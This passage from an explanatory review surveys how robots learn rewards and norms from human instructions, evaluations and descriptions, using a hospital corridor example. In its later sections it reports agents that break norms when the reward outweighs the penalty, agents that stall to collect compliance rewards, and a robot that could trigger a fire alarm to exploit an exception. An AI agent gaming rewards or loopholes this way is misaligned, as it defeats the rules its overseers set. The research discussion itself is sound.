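| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Picking at random would earn 0 on average and perfect knowledge would earn 1.75, so one message took the best listener a little over halfway to the maximum. Inferring the teacher's horizon worked about as well as knowing it, which is useful because a robot usually can't know how far ahead its teacher is thinking.

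The pragmatic listener outperformed the literal listener only on instructions, earning 0.42 more from them but 0.07 less from descriptions. It did not take the values in descriptions literally, because its model of the guide predicts exaggeration. In that model, a guide may say "spotted is +2" when the true value is +1, because the higher number steers a tourist more firmly. But participants nearly always chose true descriptions.

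The participants' honesty is encouraging for teaching norms. A nurse who called the grey corridor forbidden just to keep the robot in the white one would hide the difference between what the staff tolerate and what they forbid. However, the participants could look up the exact value of every feature at any time, and nurses have no such list for corridors.

### Learning from free-form comments

Two years earlier, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, let teachers write whatever they liked. They had 104 pairs of people play ten rounds of a game. In each round, one player had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes whose values they didn't know. The other player, who could see the values, then sent comments by chat. The researchers sorted the comments into three forms.

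| Form | Example | What the learner applies it to | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Not a good move" | Everything the robot collected | 63% |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | The objects in the corner named | 6% |
| Descriptive | "I think Yellow is bad" | The feature named | 34% |

The imperative comments are instructions given after the fact. They were rare, probably because it is easier to say that pink squares are valuable than to spell out a route. Teachers mostly described at first and moved towards evaluation as the learner improved. People in Chi and Malle's experiments also instructed less as their robot improved, but they could not give descriptions, so some of their early instructions may have been substitutes for them.

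To learn from all three forms, Sumers and colleagues treated each comment as a measurement. Software gives the comment a sentiment score ζ, which is positive for approval and negative for disapproval. The form of the comment determines a list f of the features it concerns. The learner then assumes that

ζ = f · w + noise

and uses Bayesian linear regression to find the weights w that best explain the scores.

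A description can correct how a robot has interpreted an evaluation. Suppose the robot brings medication to the ward through the red corridor, and the nurse, who sees only that it has arrived, types "Good job". If this scores +17, a learner with the researchers' settings splits the credit and raises the weights of red and the ward from 0 to about 16 each. The nurse then finds out which way the robot came and types "The red corridor is bad", which scores −16. Red's weight drops to about −15, and the ward's rises to about 45, because the learner now attributes all of the earlier praise to the ward.

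This method loses some of the information in an instruction. It treats "You should have taken white" as praise for the white route's features, without comparing them to the alternatives, so red's weight doesn't change. The Brown robot's formula for instructions includes that comparison.

The researchers built three learners. The *literal* one used the regression unchanged. The *pragmatic* one added the assumptions that a comment with neutral sentiment is a recommendation and that features the teacher doesn't mention are probably not worth pursuing. The third was a small neural network that learned from the recorded games to predict the teacher's rewards. Another 148 people then each taught one of these learners. In a separate test, the researchers gave the learners comments of only one form, from many teachers. Scores are percentages of the highest possible score.

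| Learner | Taught live by one person | Descriptions only, many teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 | 40.6 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 | 58.2 |
| Neural network | 35.0 | 53.2 |
| Human | 44.3 | – |

The pragmatic learner came close to the human players, who had the advantage of seeing their own scores. Its added assumptions helped most with descriptions. The learner scored 50.4 when it learned only from evaluations and 31.7 when it learned only from imperatives. In this game, an imperative pointed to a corner with five assorted objects, so the learner could infer little about any one of them. The lower score therefore doesn't mean that instruction is a poor way to teach in general.

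The two learners that did better with descriptions would both have trouble with prohibitions. The neural network misread descriptions of what was bad, because few teachers in its training data had written any. The pragmatic learner starts by assuming that a description names something good, which suits a game in which "pink circles" means "collect pink circles". But "Red corridors are for surgical staff only" contains no obviously negative word, so this learner would probably take it as a recommendation to use those corridors.

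### When the robot doesn't know what the instruction means

A learner can't use an instruction unless it knows which action the teacher means. *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) studies a robot that recognises a gesture as an instruction but has to learn the gesture's meaning from evaluations.

Their robot keeps a preference p(s, a) for each action in each state, and also a preference p(i, a) for each action given each gesture i. When the teacher makes gesture i in state s, the robot tries an action a and receives an evaluation f of +1 or −1. With a step size of β, it then updates both preferences:

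p(s, a) ← p(s, a) + βf

p(i, a) ← p(i, a) + βf

The robot updates its action preferences for a state only when it is in that state, but it updates those for a gesture wherever the teacher uses it. If a nurse points left at several junctions and shakes her head whenever the robot turns right, the robot learns what pointing left means and can obey the gesture at a junction it has never seen. It also remembers which gesture it saw in each state, so she doesn't need to repeat it there. At each step, the robot follows whichever set of preferences, the state's or the gesture's, more clearly favours one action.

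This can greatly reduce what the robot has to learn. One version of the researchers' object-sorting task had 864 states and nine actions, so a robot that learned from evaluations alone would have to learn up to 7,776 preferences. With nine gestures, it would have to learn 864 links between states and gestures and 81 preferences for the gestures, or 945 items in all.

In a simulated object-sorting task, Najar and colleagues found that adding unlabelled instructions to evaluation cut the number of steps needed to learn by 80%. The simulated teacher evaluated every action and never made a mistake. With evaluation alone, 99% of sessions took at most 503 steps, and adding instructions lowered that limit to 103, so the 80% figure is for the slowest sessions rather than typical ones.

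The gain shrank quickly when the teacher was less thorough. With instructions in only half of the states, the robot needed 430 steps, about 15% fewer than with no instructions. When 30% of the instructions were wrong, it needed 568 steps, more than with no instructions, although it was still faster in most sessions.

The researchers also ran the task on a real robot. Adding instructions reduced the average session from 235 steps to 135 in a simple version of the task and from 470 to 166 in a harder one, reductions of about 43% and 65%. These figures are more realistic, but they come from four sessions per condition, all taught by the paper's first author. Neither experiment included a robot that knew the gestures from the start, so the results don't show how much time the learning robot spent working out what they meant.

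The teacher's evaluations also kept a robot from misinterpreting gestures in a simulated maze. Some places in the maze had two equally good moves. Without the evaluations, a robot that learned from a built-in reward function could settle on one move while the teacher's gesture meant the other, and then attach the wrong meaning to the gesture. The same could happen with the white and grey corridors, which are equally long, if the robot's only reward were for reaching the ward.

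### Using language to choose the features

A description helps only if the reward model has a feature for what the teacher describes. A robot that can't detect floor colour has no weight to adjust when the nurse mentions red corridors. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), by researchers at MIT and New York University, addresses this with a method called FLEX. It uses language to choose the features and sets their weights from demonstrations, a form of instruction that shows the robot a whole path.

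After watching the robot, a person types a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model then edits the list of features in three steps:

1. It adds a feature if none on the list covers the complaint, in this case the distance to the laptop, and writes the code to measure it.
2. It broadens features that are too narrow, for instance from laptops to all electronics.
3. It removes features that don't matter, such as the distance to a wooden bowl.

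The robot then fits a weight to each remaining feature, assuming that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and so prefers paths with a higher total reward.

FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 in seven navigation scenarios on a 9-by-9 grid, where 0 is the worst possible path for the robot and 1 is the best. In the scenario that required all three edits, it scored 0.99, compared with 0.69 for a method that only adds features and 0.83 for one that only removes them. Asking the language model for a new list in a single step scored 0.78. All of these tests used GPT-4o, and a newer model might need less guidance.

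Twelve people also used FLEX and the two single-edit methods to correct a simulated robot arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both for understanding their intent. However, the researchers told them which preference to teach, so the study didn't test how well people can put their own preferences into words.

According to the paper, FLEX relies on the language model's common sense and breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. The model could probably guess that a robot should keep away from operating theatres. Common sense would help it less with an arbitrary local rule, such as one favouring white floors over grey. The broadening step could also extend a rule to places where the staff never meant it to apply.

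FLEX also ignores what a correction shows about the strength of a norm. If someone says "Stay even further away from the laptop", it learns that the laptop matters but not that it should matter more. It then has to learn the norm's strength from the demonstrations, which have the same limitation as the instruction at the lift. If white's weight is 1, red's could still be −1 or −4 after a demonstrated trip through white.

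## What do the two kinds of feedback reveal together that neither reveals alone?

A single trip through the white corridor is consistent with many reward functions, and repeating the trip rules out few of them. As Hsiung and colleagues mention, Ng and Russell noticed early on that more than one reward function can produce the same policy.

Much of this ambiguity is harmless. If all the staff's rewards doubled, white would still be the best corridor, although a robot with a softmax policy would take it on 98% of trips instead of 85%. *Potential-based shaping* changes the rewards without changing any choice. For example, the robot could gain an extra 1.8 for entering the white corridor and lose 2 for leaving its first cell. With γ at 0.9, the loss is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 at the lift, so the two cancel out. No feedback about behaviour could reveal such a change.

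Adding the same amount to every step's reward is safe only if the task never ends. With the staff's weights plus 1 per step, waiting at the lift forever would be worth 10, while a delivery through grey would be worth 9.73, so the robot would stay where it was if a bed blocked white.

The important ambiguity is between reward functions that lead to the same behaviour until the situation changes, such as when a bed blocks the white corridor.

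### When a bed blocks the white corridor

The robot that started from weights of 0 and didn't look ahead learned something different from each comment. The table shows how it would behave with all three corridors open and with white blocked.

| Feedback so far | Takes white when all are open | Takes grey when white is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 50% |
| Instruction: white | 58% | 50% |
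| Evaluation: red at −1 | 42% | 73% |
| Instruction, then evaluation | 74% | 73% |

The instruction still leaves grey and red tied. The criticism makes grey's weight 1 higher than red's, so the robot picks grey about 73% of the time when white is blocked. The criticism gives the robot no reason to prefer white to grey, so the instruction matters, but only while white is open.

A robot that plans ahead needs more criticism, because red is the shortest route. Suppose γ is 0.9, each comment changes the weights once, and the robot already knows that the ward is worth 10. After the instruction to take white, it would still choose red over grey on 75% of trips when white is blocked. One criticism of red lowers this to 59%, and a second lowers it to 36%.

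Even a correct ranking of the corridors doesn't settle whether the robot should use the grey corridor or wait for somebody to move the bed, because neither comment compared a corridor with waiting. The nurse could settle this by saying "Take the grey corridor" while the bed is in the way.

### Feedback as a choice

Each of these comments tells the robot that the nurse prefers one thing to another. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, turn this idea into a general account of feedback. They treat whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options C, which the person may never have listed. A *grounding function* ψ translates each option into robot behaviour, so that the learner can work out its reward. The person is Boltzmann-rational, so the probability of choosing option c* is

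P(c* | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c*))) / Σ_c exp(β r(ψ(c)))

where r is the reward function, the sum covers all options c in C, and β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If an option could lead to several behaviours, the formula uses their average reward.

Milli (2022) argues for this formula in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*. If all we know about a person is that their choices fall short of the best possible reward by some average amount, the formula gives the probability distribution with the highest entropy, which is the one that adds the least further information. A larger shortfall means a smaller β. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the formula turns into inequalities like those for the white corridor, where the chosen option must be at least as good as every other.

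The formula gives the Brown robot's rule for instructions as a special case. The options are the actions available in a state, and their values Q take the place of rewards:

P(a | s, r) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b))

This is the robot's softmax policy with β instead of τ. The only difference is that Jeon and colleagues calculate Q with the best possible behaviour after the action, while the Brown robot's Q is calculated with further softmax choices.

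In a *pairwise comparison*, a person sees two paths, ξ₁ and ξ₂, and picks one. With only two options, the formula becomes

P(ξ₁ preferred to ξ₂) = exp(βr(ξ₁)) / (exp(βr(ξ₁)) + exp(βr(ξ₂))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(ξ₁) − r(ξ₂))))

which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. With the staff's values of 6.29 for grey and 5 for red and β at 1, a nurse would choose grey in 78% of comparisons. Since β multiplies the difference in reward, a careless nurse who cares a lot about the corridors would give the same answers as a careful one who cares less.

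A reward model can also learn from less obvious kinds of feedback. A nurse who switches the robot off instead of leaving it alone shows that she prefers it to stand still rather than carry on. If she does this as it enters grey, she supplies the comparison with waiting that was missing above. An untrodden carpet can also be feedback if crossing it would be a short cut, because people must have avoided it on purpose.

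### Combining the evidence

A learner can weigh reward functions in the same way as the policies a teacher might want, by starting with a prior and updating it after each comment. If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward function, their probabilities simply multiply, whatever kinds they are:

P(r | c₁, …, c_n) ∝ P(r) P(c₁ | r) P(c₂ | r) … P(c_n | r)

In the corridor example, three candidate reward functions start out equally likely, the robot doesn't look ahead, and β = 1. The nurse says "Take the white corridor" when all three corridors are open. Later, when white is blocked, she expects the robot to take grey and criticises it for proposing red. Her criticism amounts to choosing grey over red.

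| Weights (white, grey, red) | After the instruction | After the criticism | After both | After three of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, −4 | 41% | 39% | 49% | 77% |
| 2, 0, 0 | 36% | 21% | 23% | 8% |
| 0, 0, −4 | 23% | 40% | 28% | 15% |

The first two candidates both favour white, so the instruction barely separates them. The criticism does little to separate the first from the third, because both have red well below grey. Only the first candidate, the staff's own weights, makes both comments likely, so it is clearly the most probable once the learner has received both.

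### Where evaluation fits badly

To treat praise and punishment as choices between robot behaviours, Jeon and colleagues assume that people judge a robot against what they expected of it. Every evaluation then becomes a comparison between two paths, where praise means that the robot's path was better than the expected one and punishment means that it was worse.

The robot sees the path it took but not the path the nurse expected. If she expected red and praises the robot for taking grey, she has ranked grey above red, but a robot that wrongly believes she expected white will conclude that grey is better than white. If the robot does what she expected, the two paths are the same, and the formula gives praise and criticism a probability of one half each, whatever the rewards. This prediction doesn't match the behaviour of participants who clearly criticised a virtual dog for repeating its usual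 detour.

The scheme also has only two scores, +1 and −1, so it can't use milder or stronger ratings. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) extend it to ratings by treating each possible score for a path as an option. However, they ground every score in the path itself, so all scores have the same reward. The choice formula then makes them equally probable, and the reward model can't learn anything from which score is given. Metz and colleagues therefore add a separate requirement that a path's reward should equal its score.

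*MAVRL* drops the idea that a rating is a choice. It assumes that a person feels a path's quality with some random error and reports a score according to which of several cutpoints the feeling exceeds. The probability of score k is

P(k | ξ, r) = F(ψ_k − r(ξ)) − F(ψ_{k−1} − r(ξ))

where F is the logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and ψ_k is now the cutpoint between scores k and k + 1. The cutpoints needn't be evenly spaced, so the step from 6 to 7 can mean more than the step from 2 to 3. The learner can multiply this probability with those for other feedback, even though it isn't a reward-rational choice.

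The Brown group's evaluation formula doesn't give a probability. A loss of −f log π(a | s) corresponds to a likelihood of π(a | s) raised to the power f. When f is −1, that is 1/π(a | s), which can't be less than 1, so repeated criticism can keep pushing a weight down without limit. If the robot instead treated a criticism of red as a comparison with grey, each repetition would move the weights less than the last, because the predicted probability that the nurse prefers grey would already be higher.

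### Do teachers choose in this way?

Hsiung and colleagues at Brown object more broadly that teachers differ in personality, teaching style and goals, and may not always act in a Boltzmann-rational way. They intended their own learner to be flexible about the teacher's strategy, but their rule for instructions has the same mathematical form as the choice formula, so the objection also applies to that half of their method.

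Milli answers the part of the objection that a teacher may choose an action because it is informative, even if another would earn more reward. Milli proves that, in games where the person and the robot share a payoff, assuming the person is reward-rational is more robust than assuming they are deliberately teaching. Experiments with human data supported this. So a nurse who takes an odd route to make a point would not necessarily ruin the robot's learning.

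But people also depart from the formula when they give in to temptation. Milli shows that a learner that treats such people as rational can't recover the preferences they would have on reflection. A nurse who is late with a patient's medication might wave the robot down the red corridor and regret it an hour later. Learning from such choices requires a different kind of question, such as which options she would like to have in the first place.

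The objection applies most strongly to treating the choice between instruction and evaluation as further evidence. Jeon and colleagues call this *meta-choice*. For example, if a nurse switches the robot off when she could have corrected it, its behaviour was probably worse than a correction could fix. In Chi and Malle's experiments, though, the choice of method also depended on the robot's progress and the teacher's trust. A robot that attributed every change of method to the reward function could mistake growing trust for a change in what the staff want.

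The robot could instead choose the method itself. Jeon and colleagues let a learner ask for the kind of feedback it expected to reduce its uncertainty most. In their tests, demonstrations were best early on, when the learner knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. This resembles how the teachers instructed less as their robot improved, and suggests they had good reason to. The resemblance is only partial, since a person comparing two paths doesn't have to score either.

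### Averaging separate reward models

Metz and colleagues tested how well learners do with many kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments. Six involved simulated bodies that had to walk, run, hop or swim, one involved a robot arm and three involved driving. The researchers used two kinds of feedback from each of three families:

- **Evaluation:** a rating from 1 to 10, or a comparison of two stretches of behaviour.
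- **Instruction:** a demonstration by an expert program, or a correction that improves on the learner's behaviour.
- **Description:** a score for a group of similar states and actions, or a comparison of two such groups.

Researchers trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback, using 10,000 pieces of feedback, and then trained an agent to maximise the learned reward. When the feedback had no errors, some kinds led to agents as good as the expert in three environments. In other environments, such as those with a swimming robot or a four-legged robot called Ant, the agents did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. Descriptions generally worked best, but demonstrations worked best for the swimming robot.

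The experiments also show reward ambiguity in practice. In the Humanoid environment, agents came close to the expert's performance even though the learned rewards correlated poorly with the true ones, especially after demonstrations. In Ant, the correlation was high but the agents did poorly. A reward model's accuracy on recorded behaviour is therefore a weak guide to how an agent trained on it will behave.

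To imitate human error, the researchers added random noise to the rewards behind the feedback. For demonstrations, they disturbed the recorded states and actions instead. Descriptions held up best as noise increased, while ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agents, particularly those trained on corrections, perhaps because it stopped the model from relying on tiny differences between similar behaviours. Real teachers' mistakes may be less evenly spread than this noise.

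Metz and colleagues combined the six reward models by averaging their predictions, either equally or with more weight on the more certain models. In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged body has to run, the combination matched the best single kind of feedback. In Walker2d, it did no better than the average single kind, and sometimes did worse.

Smaller combinations looked more promising. In preliminary tests in HalfCheetah, every pair that left out corrections did better than either kind of feedback alone, while adding corrections tended to hurt. Those tests used only four training runs each and a simpler method that scored single steps. The results favor choosing the kinds of feedback carefully over using as many as possible.

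### Training one reward model on everything

*MAVRL* trains a single reward model on demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and *stops*, in which a person halts the agent. A stop becomes more probable as the agent's mistakes accumulate. Multiplying the likelihoods for all four kinds is easy, but working out the exact probability of every possible reward function isn't. The method therefore trains a neural network q that gives each state and action a mean reward and a variance, by maximising

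Σ_m E_q[log p_m(D_m | R)] − λ₁ KL(q ‖ p) + λ₂ T

Here D_m is the feedback of kind m, and the first term measures how well the learned rewards explain the feedback of every kind. The second term keeps q close to the prior p, using KL, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. T encourages agreement between the learned rewards and a second network that estimates the long-term value of actions.

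The first two terms form a lower bound on the log-probability of the feedback when λ₁ is 1. The paper has no theorem about how close the result comes to the exact answer. In the paper's tests on grids, the method performed at least as well as a sampling method and took about 5 seconds instead of 155.

Demonstrations combined with ratings are the closest match to instruction with evaluation. The researchers tested them in three grids and three control tasks, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is about the level of an agent trained on the true reward. In the main test, each kind of feedback came in a fixed amount, so mixtures had more feedback in total. The table comes from a further test in which every mixture had the same total number of items. The table omits two control tasks in which nearly every method scored close to 100.

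| Environment | Demonstrations | Ratings | Demonstrations and ratings | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 45.4 | 61.6 | 99.1 | 61.9 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 60.7 | 64.7 | 88.2 | 52.9 |
| Grid with a trap | 45.0 | 59.2 | 55.5 | 46.3 |
| Lunar lander | 115.7 | 56.6 | 101.4 | 112.4 |

The cliff result is the best evidence here that instruction and evaluation can supply different information, because using both worked far better than using either alone, with no more items to learn from. The gain with sparse rewards is less certain because results varied widely between runs. In the trap grid, using both worked about as well as using ratings alone, and in the lunar lander, adding ratings to demonstrations made the agent worse.

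Equal numbers of demonstrations and ratings don't represent equal effort, since a demonstration covers a whole path and a rating covers only a short stretch of one. In the grids, the combination of all four kinds of feedback may have scored low because the automatic search that divided the total among them failed to find a good split. The search could have assigned nearly all of the total to demonstrations and ratings, so the low scores don't show that more variety is harmful.

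Even when the learner behaved well, it hadn't necessarily found the right rewards. The researchers measured the error in its rewards with *EPIC distance*, which is 0 for reward functions that differ only by shaping, positive scaling or an added constant. In the main test, the learner scored 99.7 in the cliff grid when it used both demonstrations and ratings, but its EPIC distance was 0.588, hardly better than the 0.593 for ratings alone. Using all four kinds of feedback reduced the distance to 0.481.

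To see whether such errors matter when circumstances change, the researchers kept the learned rewards, altered the environment, much like putting a bed in the white corridor, and trained a new policy. When agents in two of the grids made more random moves, rewards learned from all four kinds of feedback held up better than rewards learned from a single kind. In the lunar lander, rewards learned from demonstrations alone still did better. All of the feedback came from programs, so the tests don't show how well the method works with a nurse's habits.

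### What happens when the feedback conflicts?

Averaging separate models did much worse than training a shared one in most of *MAVRL*'s comparisons. Averaging scored 94 in the grid with sparse rewards, 55 in the grid with the cliff, 47 in the grid with the trap and 60 in the lunar lander. In the main test, the shared model trained on all four kinds of feedback scored 100, 100, 95 and 94 in the same environments.

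The researchers attribute the difference partly to separate models having rewards with different scales and shaping. These can't be the whole explanation, because if each model had found the true rewards up to a positive scale and some shaping, averaging their rewards would lead to the same best policy. Differences in scale become a problem when the models also make other errors.

For example, a model trained on instructions might give the white, grey and red corridors weights of 0.67, −0.33 and −0.33. A model trained on ratings from 1 to 10 might give them 5, 7 and 1, because the nurse who rated the trips liked quick deliveries and the white corridor was crowded that week. Grey then has the highest average weight. If the same ratings were rescaled to run from −1 to 1, grey's lead over white in the ratings would shrink from 2 to 0.44, and white would have the highest average. The robot's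 choice of corridor would therefore depend on how the rating scale was numbered.

Rescaling each model's output to a standard range, as Metz and colleagues did in their preliminary tests, prevents this. But rescaling also gives a model trained on one instruction the same weight as a model trained on 500 ratings.

A shared model counts each instruction and each evaluation as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose three instructions favour white over grey, one evaluation favours grey over white, and all four choices are equally reliable, with β at 1. The best-fitting weights place white ln 3, or about 1.1, above grey, so the model predicts that the teacher would choose white 75% of the time. If each kind of feedback had its own model, each model would learn from unanimous feedback. One would place white as far above grey as its prior allowed, the other would do the opposite, and their average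 would depend mostly on those priors.

The shared model has a corresponding weakness, which is that it can give bad feedback a lot of influence if the designer overestimates how reliable that feedback is. *MAVRL* tested this by corrupting each kind of feedback in turn without telling the learner. The table shows how much of its normal score the learner kept when it used all four kinds.

| Corrupted feedback | Cliff | Sparse rewards | Trap |
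|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 90% | 90% | 96% |
| Ratings | 100% | 100% | 105% |
| Stops | 100% | 90% | 105% |
| Demonstrations | 38% | 50% | 77% |
| All four | 43% | 50% | 56% |

Other feedback made up for bad ratings but not for bad demonstrations. The corrupted demonstrations came from an almost random demonstrator with a β of 0.1, but the learner assumed a β of 10, so it treated many aimless steps as strong evidence. A robot that relies this heavily on its teacher's instructions could learn the wrong corridor from a few careless ones, even if her ratings were sound. Averaging limits the damage because each of six equally scaled models contributes only a sixth of the total, but a bad model's share stays the same however much good feedback the others receive.

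The corrupted comparisons, ratings and demonstrations contained random errors, which tend to cancel out as feedback accumulates, whereas a consistent bias does not. The corrupted stops were consistently biased because the simulated teacher intervened far less readily than the learner assumed, but the other kinds of feedback made up for it. A bias towards the wrong behaviour could do more harm. If a nurse's ratings always favour quick deliveries while her instructions follow the hospital's rule, a shared model that allows only for random error will treat her preference for speed as part of the norm, and more ratings will make it more confident. Separate models would at least let a designer see that the ratings put grey above white and the instructions don't, but the designer still couldn't tell whether the conflict is between two methods or between two nurses.

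A shared model could also correct the bias if its formula for ratings included an extra term for speed. The model would learn from the instructions how much the corridors themselves matter, and would treat any remaining preference for quick trips in the ratings as the nurse's bias. This works only if she gives both kinds of feedback and the designer has thought of speed as a possible bias.

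## Can a reward function express a norm?

A reward model can learn only what a reward function can express, even if a single hospital nurse does all the teaching and never makes a mistake. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, argue that a reward function isn't enough for norms. They would have a robot store its norms as explicit rules it can reason about, and pursue rewards only within those rules.

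### Penalties as prices

A robot that maximises reward breaks a norm whenever the reward it gains by doing so exceeds the penalty. In the corridor example, the robot avoided the red route because reaching the ward was worth only 10. If a delivery is worth W, the white route is worth 1 + 0.729W and the red route −4 + 0.9W, so the robot takes the red route past the operating theatres once W exceeds about 29. If a bed blocks the white route, the robot takes the red route instead of the grey one once W exceeds about 17.5.

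Arnold and his co-authors describe an agent in a shop with a trinket that costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the agent. Buying it earns the agent 30, while stealing it earns 60, minus a punishment of 100 if the shop catches the agent. If we ignore a small penalty for time spent in the shop, stealing earns more on average when the chance of getting caught is below 30%. A robot that inferred its rewards from this agent's behaviour would learn to shoplift too.

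The simplest reply is to raise the penalty for red. If no delivery is worth more than 100, making red worse than white by slightly more than 17.1 is enough to keep the robot on white. But a reward model has to learn this gap from feedback, and an instruction to take white for a delivery worth 10 shows only that the gap is at least 1.71. A robot that assumed the smallest gap consistent with that instruction would take red for any delivery worth more than 10.

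Another reply is to rank norms above the task, so that no delivery can outweigh them. Arnold and colleagues forbid an agent to enter the nearer of two goals in a 3-by-3 grid, and it learns the best route to the other. Ordinary penalties can produce the same ranking if they are large enough. In Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), Agata Ciabattoni and Emery Neufeld of TU Wien describe a way to compute such penalties. Their method treats each norm as a separate objective and finds penalties that make an optimal agent violate the norms as little as possible, giving priority to the most important norms.

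However, a strict ranking can stop a robot from doing its job. Every trip carries a slight risk of bumping into a patient, so if the norm against this outranks everything else, the robot does best to stay at the lift. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, point out that agents in risky environments can ignore both their task and their less important norms. They therefore let a large improvement on a lower norm outweigh a slight loss on a higher one, which partly restores the trade-offs that a strict ranking rules out.

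A finite penalty isn't always a mistake, since people also break norms for good reasons. But it treats a justified exception the same way as a violation that gains more reward than it loses. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) gives the example of a driver who speeds to get a dying child to hospital. If a second norm requires speeding in such a case, there is no reason to punish the driver. A fixed penalty would still reduce the driver's reward for speeding, and the driver would slow down if the reward function gave the child's life too low a value. Similarly, the staff might open the red corridor to robots during an evacuation. A robot that had learned only a weight of −4 for red would still be penalized for each use.

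### Norms that depend on the past

The norm "Return what you borrowed" applies to a robot that borrowed a wheelchair an hour ago, but not to a robot in the same place that borrowed nothing. Reward functions usually rely on the *Markov assumption*, which is that the current state and action contain everything relevant. If the state doesn't record the loan, both robots get the same reward for the same action.

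Arnold and colleagues show the difficulty with an abstract example of three states, which could be a pharmacy, a ward and the lift between them. A robot that reaches the lift from the pharmacy must go on to the ward, and one that reaches it from the ward must go back to the pharmacy. If the state is only the robot's location, its policy has to treat all visits to the lift alike. Suppose it turns towards the ward with probability x. In the long run it also arrives from the ward on a share x of its visits, so the share of wrong turns is

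x² + (1 − x)²

This is never below one half. A robot that always turns towards the ward is right on its first trip from the pharmacy and wrong on every later one.

*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) tested a similar problem in a simulation of consent. A care robot had to start giving care when a person asked for it and continue until the person withdrew consent. At each step, the person had a 10% chance of asking for care and a 10% chance of withdrawing consent. The state showed any such signal given at that step and whether the robot had just provided care. The researchers gave an inverse reinforcement learner 30 correct sequences of 30 steps each. In each of 500 trials, the policy it learned was wrong on 30% to 70% of steps.

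This experiment is weaker evidence about memory than it seems. The state includes the robot's last action, so the robot could follow the norm by obeying any new signal and otherwise repeating that action. But the learner could assign rewards only to the six states, whatever the robot did in them. Because the next signal doesn't depend on the current state, such rewards make the same action best in every state, so the robot either always gives care or never does. Rewarding the right action in each state would have taught the robot this norm, though it would not help the robot at the lift.

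Kasenberg and colleagues argue that designers can't know in advance what missing information to add to the state, such as where the robot came from or what it has borrowed, because knowing which parts of the past matter is nearly the same as knowing the norm. Storing the robot's entire history doesn't help either, since the robot would never be in the same state twice and couldn't generalise. Kasenberg and colleagues accept that a learner could work out what to remember while it learns the rewards.

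### When rewarding compliance backfires

Some norms apply only after a particular event. Someone who borrows a wheelchair may have to return it within a set time. A robot that has broken the rules by entering the red corridor may have to leave by the nearest exit. Logicians call the robot's duty to leave a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, because it applies once somebody has violated another norm.

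The *restraining bolt* technique, named after a device that controls droids in Star Wars, can handle such norms. A designer writes each norm as a formula in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of events with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Software turns the formula into an *automaton*, which has a limited number of memory states and moves between them as events occur. The robot adds the automaton's current state to its own state, so it can track the past events that matter to the norm. It receives an extra reward whenever its history satisfies the formula.

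Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, found that agents rewarded for compliance got stuck in cycles. This happened because a conditional rule counts as satisfied when its condition is false. During the day, when patients are awake, a robot complies with "If patients are asleep, stay out of the grey corridor" at every step, even when it is standing at the lift, so it collects more rewards the longer it takes over a delivery.

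Their example is a merchant in a small grid who earns 50 for collecting wood or ore and 100 for bringing either to market. A norm forbids collecting wood, and the merchant earns r for every step that complies with it. Starting among bandits, the merchant could deliver only ore, deliver both materials, or stay with the bandits for 15 steps until the game ends with a penalty of 50. Delivering only ore is better than delivering both if

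r > 50 + 100γ⁶

and better than staying with the bandits if

r < (50 + 50γ¹³ + 100γ⁸) / (γ⁸(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴))

When γ is 0.9, r would have to be more than 103.1 and less than 60.0, so no reward for compliance can make the merchant both obey the norm and finish the task.

Neufeld and colleagues solve this with *normative restraining bolts*, which penalise violations instead. In the merchant example, staying with the bandits then earns nothing, so the penalty has no upper limit, and any penalty above 103.1 makes the merchant deliver only ore. A designer can also give each norm its own penalty. A robot might lose 4 points for entering the red corridor and another 1 for each step it stays there when it could leave. With only the first penalty, it would have no extra reason to leave once inside. For a deadline, the automaton records the loan, and the robot incurs the penalty if the deadline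 passes before it returns the wheelchair.

The same problem arises if a robot accumulates praise and its teacher praises any permitted move, as some of the dog trainers did. The teacher would do better to criticise violations instead.

Penalties also leave a loophole. If a fire alarm opens the red corridor to robots, a robot could set off the alarm and take the short cut without being penalised. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) studies this kind of *norm avoidance*. Its agent learns separate estimates for its task, its compliance and the exceptions that set norms aside. One version penalises non-compliance when the agent itself was responsible for the exception, but not when something else caused it.

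### Norms, goals and tastes in one number

Red's weight of −4 could be the sum of a prohibition and one nurse's dislike of red floors. The robot can choose a corridor using only the sum as long as nothing changes. If the nurse moves to another hospital, the robot should disregard her taste and still follow the prohibition, but it can't work out how much of the −4 to keep.

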